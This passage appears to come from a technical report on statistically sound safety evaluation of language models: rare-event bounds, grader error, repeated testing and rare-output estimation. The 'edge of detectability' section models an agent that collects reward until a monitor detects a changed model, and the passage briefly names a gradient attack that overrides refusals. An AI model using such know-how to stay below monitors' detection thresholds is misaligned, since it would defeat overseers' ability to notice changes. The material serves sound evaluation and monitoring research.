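Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 responses would pass AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time. A run with no failures supports at most the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, and Kaur recommends publishing that figure instead of stating that no harmful output appeared.

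A clean run, in which the behaviour never appears, can be strong evidence about a common behaviour but almost worthless for a rare one, even with the same number of prompts. Suppose the rate is either p or half of p. If p is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If p is 0.1%, it divides them by only about 1.3.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. With 29,956 responses, a model whose true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit of 1 in 10,000, still fails 26% of the time. The developer can instead allow a few occurrences and draw more responses:

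| Occurrences seen | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Responses needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/N | about 77,500 |

If the developer plans for 77,500 responses and accepts up to three occurrences, the same model passes 99% of the time. The developer has to choose how many occurrences to accept before seeing the results.

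### Comparing two models

Finding out whether training changed a rate takes many more responses than bounding it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of responses from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 responses per model. The expected counts are then about 24 occurrences from one model and 47 from the other, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. With only 10,000 responses per model, the expected counts are one and two.

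Higher rates and larger changes take far fewer responses to detect. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes 4,670 responses per model, and distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 10 in 10,000 takes roughly 11,000. A non-significant result therefore means little unless we know how small a difference the test could have detected.

### Many prompts or many samples per prompt

Both calculations assume independent responses, but responses to the same prompt are not independent if the prompt itself triggers the behaviour. Consider a behaviour with an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, tested with 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts. If every prompt produces the behaviour at that rate, the test has a more than 99.99% chance of finding it. If the behaviour instead always occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, the chance is only about 1%, because at least one of the 100 prompts must be a trigger. Testing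 100,000 different prompts with one response each would almost certainly find the behaviour in either case.

More prompts are never worse for finding a behaviour when the total number of responses is fixed. With J prompts and m responses to each, the chance of missing it is

[ average over prompts of (1 − pₓ)^m ]^J

where pₓ is the behaviour's probability on prompt x. The average of a power is at least the power of the average, so for a given total of J × m, this expression is smallest when m is 1. The two designs do equally well only if every prompt has the same pₓ.

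Survey statisticians describe the loss with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. In the example, ρ is 0 for the evenly spread behaviour, so all 100,000 responses count, but ρ is 1 for the all-or-nothing behaviour, so they count as only 100. Prompts that share a template also form groups. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 294. Using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives only a rough limit, because the design effect comes from a formula for variances.

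Real failures can be very unevenly distributed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many versions of mathematics questions by varying the parameters of templates. For one model and template, the distribution of failures across the values of one parameter had a total variation distance of at least 0.82 from a uniform distribution, where 1 is the maximum. Nine other pairs of model and template had no failures in 100,000 evaluations.

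A report should therefore state what it counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The test sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt. Kaur makes a similar point about expert red-teaming, in which a tester who searches for harmful output by sending 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has completed only one trial.

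Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is still useful when a developer has found a suspicious prompt and wants to estimate how likely it is to produce the behaviour. It also makes sense when creating a new prompt takes far more work than sampling another response, as with a hand-built software environment.

### When the grader makes mistakes

When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 responses show the behaviour, and the grader flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 9 true cases and about 100 others, so only about 8% of the flags are correct.

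A standard correction recovers the true rate from the share of flagged responses:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000, as it should be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and give a formula for its uncertainty. Let p̂ be the share of n test responses that the grader flags, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. People have labelled m₁ true cases and m₀ clean responses to measure s and f. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

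[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

In the example, even if s and f were known exactly, the standard error would be about 12 per 100,000, which is larger than the estimated rate of 10. If the developer measured f on 10,000 clean responses, the standard error would be about 37 per 100,000. The developer would need about 92,000 labelled clean responses for uncertainty about f to add no more error than the test sample does. The correction is much more practical for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide when a mediocre grader flags 30% of a very large test set.

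For a rare behaviour, it is better to have people read every flagged response. They would read about 109, discard the false alarms and keep about 9 true cases. Dividing that count by the sensitivity again gives 10 per 100,000, now with a standard error of about 3.3, if the readers make no mistakes.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected items alone (here, the responses the grader flagged) give no useful limit on the number of relevant items left out, so someone has to label a random sample of the unflagged responses too. The required sample size grows in proportion to the size of the unflagged pool divided by the number of misses to rule out. To rule out 10 or more misses among the roughly 100,000 unflagged responses, a person would have to read about 26,000 of them and find no misses.

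Because that takes so many resources, developers often estimate sensitivity from a separate collection of known cases. This assumes the grader detects those cases about as well as it detects the ones the model would produce. Obvious, hand-written examples would make the estimate too high.

If the grader flags nothing, the rule of three becomes 3/(N × s), where s is the grader's sensitivity. A clean set of 2,995 responses then supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the behaviour's rate with a perfect grader, but only 0.5% with a sensitivity of 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found about that sensitivity when it compared an automated judge of transaction agents with known patterns of failure. On one of its datasets the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to scale up. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This holds unless the developer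 has established a lower limit on the sensitivity.

The corrected rate can be negative if the grader flags fewer responses than expected from its false-positive rate alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which in its case happens whenever the share flagged is below 3.2%. A zero of this kind means there are no more flags than false alarms alone would produce. To measure uncertainty, the same work repeatedly resamples both the grader's error rates and whole scientific papers, since items from one paper are related. Resampling doesn't help when a test has no failures, because every resample will also have none.

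The correction also fails when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as the grader's sensitivity approaches its false-positive rate, because the denominator approaches zero. It also notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader errs equally often on each. Fine-tuning can break this assumption. If training replaces blatant flattery with subtle flattery, the grader may catch 90% of cases from the base model but only 40% from the trained one, and the behaviour will appear to have declined by more than half even if its rate has not changed.

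### What to keep out of training

Training data should not contain the prompts in a held-out check, paraphrases of them, or other prompts from the same template. A model can learn to refuse one wording of a request while still complying with another. Splitting a dataset line by line puts near-copies in both the training set and the check, so the developer should assign each group of related prompts entirely to one or the other.

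A result with no failures applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur compared two harmful-request benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries by the words they contain. The average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Most of the user queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Still, a low failure rate on the benchmark places no limit on the rate in deployment unless the developer can show how the two populations are related.

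If the developer deliberately tests some topics more than others, weighting the results can correct for the difference between the test and real traffic. Suppose medical questions are 1% of traffic and half of the test. Each medical result then gets a weight of 0.02 and each other result a weight of 1.98. These weights are again density ratios, here over prompts, and the method requires them to be known and bounded above. It can't correct for a type of prompt that the test never includes.

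The grader should be separate from the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of evasive answer, training makes such answers more common, and the same model used as a grader will also score them highly. Two graders built from the same underlying model or the same human labels may share this weakness, so the developer should check whether they err on the same responses.

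The behaviour should also be defined before anyone reads the test responses. Someone who defines flattery afterwards can unintentionally make the definition so narrow that even the worst response doesn't count. If the developer also used the definition to filter training data, the model may have learned to avoid only the forms of the behaviour that the definition covers. It helps to have someone outside the training team write the definition and its borderline examples.

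### Repeated looks and the choice of a model

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and tests each one on 2,995 fresh prompts. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the developer releases a version because it passed, the 95% confidence no longer applies. One remedy is to test the chosen version again on new prompts. Another is to divide the 5% risk by ten before starting, which raises the requirement from 2,995 clean responses per version to 5,296.

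The same division works when one test covers many behaviours. Keeping the total risk at 5% for 50 behaviours raises each limit from 3.0/N to 6.9/N. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same need in reliability engineering and safety certification, where inspectors watch many components and most never fail.

A developer can look at the results early without invalidating a zero-failure limit if testing stops permanently at the first failure, because a run with no failures in 3,000 responses also had none in the first 1,000. The limit becomes unreliable if testing continues after a failure. For example, a developer might dismiss the failure as a fluke, make a small change that leaves the rate at 0.1%, and try again with 2,995 new prompts. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one run with no failures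 is 23%. Similarly, when comparing models, testing for a difference after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) study this problem for software that detects machine-written text. An analyst who runs two independent tests at the 5% level and acts on the more alarming result has a 9.75% chance of a false alarm. They prove that two remedies work. The analyst can either divide the permitted error among all the allowed tests beforehand, or run the entire planned sequence on human-written documents and compare the new document's most suspicious score with theirs. For twelve tests and a 1% error rate, dividing the error equally requires at least 1,199 human-written documents before any alarm is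 possible, while comparing the most suspicious scores requires 99. The paper reports no experiments, so it isn't clear which would detect more.

A developer who wants to continue testing after failures can use a betting scheme. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the behaviour's rate is below u. After each response, the developer multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(u − X), where X is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is u or higher, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the developer checks the results. With u at 0.1% and λ at 1, the stake reaches 20 after 2,998 clean responses, almost the same number as under the rule of three. But one occurrence shrinks the stake a thousandfold, and recovering from it takes about 6,900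 more clean responses. Smaller bets reduce this loss, and averaging over all values of λ does too, but averaging raises the requirement for an unbroken clean run to about 4,500 responses.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use this method to put an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. That probability falls as testing uncovers more kinds, so they also average over bets that start at different times, which gives early discoveries less weight. They tried the method on recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. When an automated grader did most of the labelling and people checked only some of its judgements, the method needed 896 human labels but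 8,943 sessions. A limit of 10% is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000, so ruling out rare failures of unforeseen kinds would take far more testing than these experiments did.

### Separate sets for discovery and confirmation

Developers also want to know which prompts trigger a behaviour. A few occurrences can suggest many false explanations. Suppose the behaviour occurs three times in a test, and the developer examines 100 yes-or-no properties of the prompts, such as whether they are long or mention money. If each property holds for half of the prompts and none is related to the behaviour, about 25 of them will still, by chance, hold for all three of the prompts that triggered it or for none of them.

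In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, they compare the model's error rate on examples with and without each property, then shuffle the property labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that pass this screen are then tested on the holdout set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

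In one analysis of 115 questions from a long-document benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one difference exceeded the threshold set by shuffling the labels. It shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set, so it was not confirmed. Such shrinkage is expected after choosing the most extreme of many results, though it doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

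The holdout set reduces false reports without eliminating them. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in this benchmark so that no real pattern remained, the discovery stage still reported at least one pattern 23% of the time. The holdout check reduced this to 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, the rate was 4.6% before the holdout check and 1.4% after it. The small samples also led to low power. In simulations with the sample sizes of their three audits, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached an 80% confirmation rate only for differences of 36 points or more.

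A good guess from the discovery stage can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to confirm a rare behaviour. If a behaviour has an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 but occurs only on a particular 1% of prompts, its rate on those prompts is 1 in 100. A tester would then need about 300 new prompts of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 30,000 from a general sample. Testers can search for a hypothesis however they like, including by following hunches, using automated attacks or reading the strangest responses, as long as they don't look at the confirmation prompts until the hypothesis is fixed. Once a developer has used those prompts to adjust a hypothesis, a grader or the model, they belong to the discovery set.

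### Whether the samples would reveal a change in the model

A check for a named behaviour ignores every other change. A monitor could instead ask whether the responses come from the base model at all. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, build on a classical limit for a test that examines one response after another. If the test has a false-alarm probability of at most α and is certain to detect the change eventually, then

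average number of responses before detection ≥ ln(1/α) / KL(trained‖base)

The best test adds up the log density ratios of the responses and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α). The museum assistant's target has a KL divergence of 0.144 nats from the base model, so detection at α = 5% takes at least 21 responses on average.

The limit can be too low for rare behaviours. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats, which permits a rise from one in a million to one in 640, gives a minimum of about 300 responses. But the test can't finish until the behaviour occurs, which takes 640 responses on average. One occurrence then adds 7.4 to the total, when 3.0 would have been enough. The test also assumes that the monitor knows both distributions. Someone who doesn't know which behaviour changed would need more responses.

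Harris and colleagues use the limit to choose the KL penalty β, which developers usually set by trial and error or adjust to hold a chosen KL divergence. In their setup, an agent replaces the base model with a trained one and collects reward until a monitor detects the change. The expected total is roughly the average reward per response times ln(1/α)/KL, so the agent does best by maximising average reward divided by KL divergence. The largest possible value of this ratio is β*, and the model that achieves it is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with β = β*. Developers can search for β* by training at a trial β and comparing the average reward with β times the KL divergence. If the reward is larger, β is too small, and if it is smaller, β is too large.

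The "edge of detectability" method maximises reward per unit of KL divergence. It sets no minimum time to detection, so the resulting model may be easy to detect despite the name. The method also requires the base model's average reward to be negative, since an unchanged model could otherwise collect reward forever. Harris and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the base model's average and a further margin from every reward. For the museum assistant, with a reward of 1 for "Not sure" before the subtraction, a margin of 0.1 gives a β* of about 0.25, a "Not sure" rate of 37% and a minimum detection time of about 3 responses. A margin of 0.01 gives a β* of about 0.78, a rate of 3.5% and about 160 responses. The developer still has to choose the margin, though it may be easier to interpret than β.

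The experiments used two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, one prompt ("Once upon a time") and a reward for longer responses. The monitor didn't have the agent's model, so it trained its own with the same method and tested for that. It detected the changed Qwen model after 1.08 responses on average and the changed Llama models after 4.4 to 6.6, with false alarms in 0% to 6% of 100 trials. These were large changes in length, a property of every response, so the results give little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses.

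A developer who has both models can compute the density ratio between them for every sampled response and read the responses with the highest ratios. This may reveal a changed behaviour that nobody thought to define. It also turns up many harmless changes of style, and it can't find a behaviour that is absent from the sample.

### A design procedure

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a behaviour's rate is below 1 in 10,000.

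1. Write down the behaviour's definition with borderline examples, the population of prompts, the limit, the confidence level and the action to take if the model fails. Decide how many occurrences the test will allow. This example allows none.

2. Divide the prompts into discovery, grader-calibration and confirmation pools. Keep prompts from the same template, source or conversation together, and lock the confirmation pool.

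3. Search the discovery pool freely. Use red-teaming, repeated samples on suspicious prompts and the responses with the highest density ratios, then settle the final list of behaviours. If the list grows, divide the 5% risk among them.

4. Measure the grader on known cases, including subtle ones and some from the trained model. If it catches 90 of 100, its sensitivity is above 82% with 97.5% confidence. This uses half of the 5% risk.

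5. Calculate the sample size from the other half. With γ at 2.5%, the requirement is ln(40)/(0.0001 × 0.82), or about 45,000 prompts with one response each. If that is too many, weaken the claim before testing begins.

6. Mix known cases into the responses without telling the people or programs that grade them. If they miss more than the calibration predicted, the result is not valid.

7. Choose the final model, then run the confirmation test once with the same system prompt and sampling settings as in deployment. A stricter top-p setting in the test could remove the behaviour from the samples but leave it in the product.

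8. Have people read every flagged response and a random sample of the others. Publish the numbers of prompts, responses and confirmed cases, the grader's error rates and the upper limit.

9. If the model fails, move the confirmation prompts to the discovery pool. The next version needs new ones, and the developer should set aside part of the 5% risk for later attempts before running the first.

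## Estimating rates too low to sample directly

A developer would need about three billion clean responses to rule out a rate of one in a billion by direct sampling. Few tests are nearly that large, but Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Several newer methods try to estimate such rates from thousands of model runs. They use assumptions in place of the missing samples, so the accuracy of each estimate depends on those assumptions.

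### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates how often prompts from one distribution trigger a behaviour by drawing prompts from another distribution, in which the behaviour is more common. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in deployment and Q(x) its probability under the distribution the tester samples from. Then

rate = average over x from Q of [ P(x)/Q(x) if x triggers the behaviour, 0 if not ]

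Suppose one deployment prompt in a million triggers the behaviour. The tester makes every such prompt 100,000 times as likely, so a tenth of the sampled prompts are triggers, and gives each trigger a weight of 0.00001 to compensate. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about 100 triggers, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its typical error is just under 10%. Direct sampling would need over 100 million prompts for the same precision.

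The two distributions need to overlap only on the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Q must give each of these prompts a positive probability, and the ratios P(x)/Q(x) must not vary too much, or the effective sample size will become very small. If half of the triggers are of a kind the tester didn't think of, and Q gives them almost no probability, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the error won't be visible in the results.

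*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, addresses the general problem of estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. In their experiments, the property was that the model's most probable next token was a chosen target.

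Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and random Python tokens ending in a colon. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to measure the true rates. For each distribution they chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimator about 65,500 samples. With that many samples, direct sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

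The first importance sampler treats each position in the prompt separately. It draws a batch of prompts and uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each input token would raise the target token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. It multiplies each input token's sampling probability by exp(effect/T), where T is a setting, and draws the next batch from the updated distribution. After 256 batches, it averages the weighted results. This is exponential tilting again, applied to prompts instead of responses, with T in the role of β.

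The second sampler reweights the probability of each whole prompt by exp(logit/T), so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the target, such as matching tokens in the last two input positions. Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical, so the sampler takes a random walk. It proposes changing one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit prompts, in the long run, in proportion to their new probabilities.

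Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the position-by-position sampler, and 2.62 for the best constant guess, which stands in for direct sampling. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. The position-by-position sampler did better on the one-layer model, probably because interactions between tokens matter less there.

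These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. When a sampler finds no prompt that produces the target token, its estimate is zero, and this happened often. The loss is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve that could turn zero into a small positive number. They scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens, but the fit still used true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer trying to find an unknown rate can't fit such a curve. That developer can conclude from an estimate of zero only that the sampler found nothing.

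Importance sampling also works when the prompt is fixed and the response is random. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the responses to match the original model's distribution. This takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues instead use a random walk over complete responses. A developer with access to both the original and altered models can compute the response weights exactly, because each model gives an explicit probability for every text. User prompts come with no such probabilities.

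### Recombining activations

Both of Wu and Hilton's samplers have to find prompts that trigger the behaviour, which can be impossible even when the rate is easy to estimate. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. Their main method of this kind is quadratic logit decomposition:

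1. Run the model on n ordinary prompts and record the final activations, from which it computes the logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated.
3. Split each set of activations into the part along one chosen direction and everything else. The direction is that of the smallest change from the average that would produce the target token.
4. Combine the first part from every prompt with the second part from every prompt, which gives n² artificial activations, and count the share that would produce the target token.

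Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, each in a way that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. Among 65,536 prompts, about 66 have an unusual first part and about 66 have an unusual second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 produce the target token, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but the true rate is zero if an unusual first part always rules out an unusual second part. Rescaling removes the correlation between the parts but doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

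The method draws its prompts from the distribution of interest, so it needs no overlap with a second prompt distribution. However, the recombined activations must resemble those from real prompts, and the sample must contain both parts that together cause the behaviour. On the four-layer model, the method's average loss was 2.16, worse than either importance sampler. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples reduced the loss only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem. A simpler method, which extrapolates from the average and spread of the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was only slightly better than the constant guess.

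### What a search for failures can establish

Even many successful attacks prove only that a failure exists. Estimating how often users will see it also requires the probabilities of the prompts that cause it. Wu and Hilton observe that any method for finding failures can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute P(x)/Q(x) for the prompts it finds. They based their random walk on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that edits a prompt until the model stops refusing.

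Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find a failure so rare that it would never occur in practice, or miss a common one because it changes the wrong part of the prompt or stops too early.

A search can, however, give a lower bound on the rate. The rate is the sum, over all prompts x, of the prompt's probability P(x) times the probability that x produces the behaviour. No term is negative, so the terms for any set of distinct prompts add up to a lower bound. The developer has to know P(x) for each prompt and confirm that the prompt produces the behaviour. For long prompts the bound is usually too small to be useful, because any particular long text is so improbable.

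Sampling from a class of prompts gives a better lower bound on the overall rate. Suppose a search suggests that a certain phrase triggers the behaviour, and 1 in 50,000 deployment prompts contain that phrase. The developer draws 100 new deployment prompts that contain it, and 30 of them produce the behaviour. The rate within the class is then above 22% with 95% confidence, so the overall rate is at least about 1 in 227,000. The 100 prompts must be a random sample of the class. If the developer instead wrote them by imitating the successful attack, the 22% applies only to imitations of that attack.

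An importance sampling estimate also gives a lower bound on the true rate, even if Q misses some triggers. If the tester samples from Q and computes the weights exactly, the estimate is never negative and its average is at most the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so one twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound with 95% confidence. This applies to the position-by-position sampler but not to the random walk, which only approximately samples from its Q. The estimate gives no upper bound, because the triggers that Q misses could have any total probability.

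The distinction also matters for training. A developer could try to make a model safer by training it to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer finds failures and trains on them. Activation methods gave worse results, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in them because they might also reduce failures that no search can find.

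### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close a response is to the rare event. For example, a developer who wants to know how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens could use the length of the response as the score.

The developer draws 1,000 prompts and finds the length that the longest 10% of responses reach, say 900 tokens. A program then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses until it has 900 new ones. It accepts a change only if the response still has at least 900 tokens, and it uses a further rule that keeps the prompts in their original relative proportions. The resulting 1,000 prompts represent the top 10% of the distribution. The longest 10% of their responses set the next threshold, and the procedure repeats. If the fifth threshold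 is 20,000 tokens, the estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. The whole procedure takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 responses. The same number of direct samples would have less than a 5% chance of containing a single response that long.

If the prompts at each stage were independent, the typical error would be about 21%, and direct sampling would need about 2.2 million responses to match it. The real error is larger because prompts that descend from the same survivor resemble each other. Errors also multiply across stages. If the true probability at each stage is 8% instead of the estimated 10%, the true rate is about 1 in 305,000, a third of the estimate.

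Splitting, like training, needs a score that gives partial credit. If a password triggers the behaviour and a nearly correct password has no effect, the near misses score no higher than any other prompt, and the program discards most of them. Consecutive stages overlap by design, but the program must also be able to reach every region where the behaviour occurs from the prompts that survive. The first prompts must come from the deployment distribution, and the program must know how probable a changed prompt is relative to the old one. Nobody knows this relative probability for ordinary user traffic, so the two applications below instead use a distribution whose probabilities can be computed.

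### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's three transformers. Their score is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, and the event occurs when the gap reaches zero. They collect activations from 65,536 prompts, rescale them, and describe each component with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. They track 2,000 points and keep roughly the top 40% at each stage, so reaching a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

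The estimate therefore applies to the fitted distribution. Its components are independent, though those of real activations may not be, and it may include activations that no prompt can produce. The fitted distribution has to overlap with the true activations, especially in the far tail, where the sample contains no data to check the fit.

To compare estimators without Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that remains finite when an estimate is zero. A setting α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor. The two are equally bad at α = 1.5, while α = 2 gives almost exactly Wu and Hilton's loss:

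| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 5 times too high | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| 5 times too low | 1.37 | 2.39 |

Suppose one method's estimates are always 10 times too high, and another's are 5 times too high half the time and 5 times too low the other half. The second method has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (1.37 against 2.96), but the first has the lower average loss at α = 2 (1.40 against 1.60) because it never underestimates.

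The experiments showed the same reversal. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest average loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance samplers often returned zero for those tokens.

Even the better estimates were rough. For the four-layer model and prompts made of capitalised Python words, the average loss at α = 1.5 was 12.8 for splitting and 90.9 for quadratic logit decomposition. Overestimates by factors of about 70 and 2,200, respectively, would produce these losses, though a few very bad estimates could account for much of each average. On hexadecimal strings, splitting did worse, with an average loss of 133.8 against 45.9 for quadratic logit decomposition. Parulekar and Liu attribute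 splitting's underestimates there to a poor fit in the tails. The reference rates are also uncertain, since a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that a developer auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates the rate. But that method was tested on three small transformers and may underestimate on another model, so its estimate isn't an upper limit on the rate.

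### Splitting with an artificial prompt distribution

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that can be accessed only through prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 points in the space where a small surrogate language model represents its tokens. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. RARETRAP makes the small changes that splitting requires to the 200 numbers, whose probabilities are known exactly.

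The tests covered two behaviours in ten open models: writing at least 20,000 tokens, and repeating the same phrases almost without end. Tests of two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, covered length alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens. Based on 3,700 responses, the estimated rate of reaching that length is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

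The rates depend heavily on the prompt distribution. NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and on 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model, the ten open models' rates ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Eshra and colleagues present these figures for comparing models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

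Turning such a rate into a limit for deployment requires a bound on the density ratios between real and artificial prompts. For strings of 40 tokens chosen from random points, that bound is likely to be enormous or infinite, because this method would almost never produce most real prompts.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates these comparisons covered. The lowest rate they report for any model is about 1 in 4,300, which a direct test of tens of thousands of responses could check. The comparisons therefore don't show how accurate the method is at one in a million, where it would save the most sampling. They also note that ties, such as many responses of exactly the same length, can bias the estimate,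 because the share above a threshold may then not be 10%.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts seen

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability, a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, for every prompt in an evaluation set. They use the highest probabilities to predict the maximum in a much larger set of prompts.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. They assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

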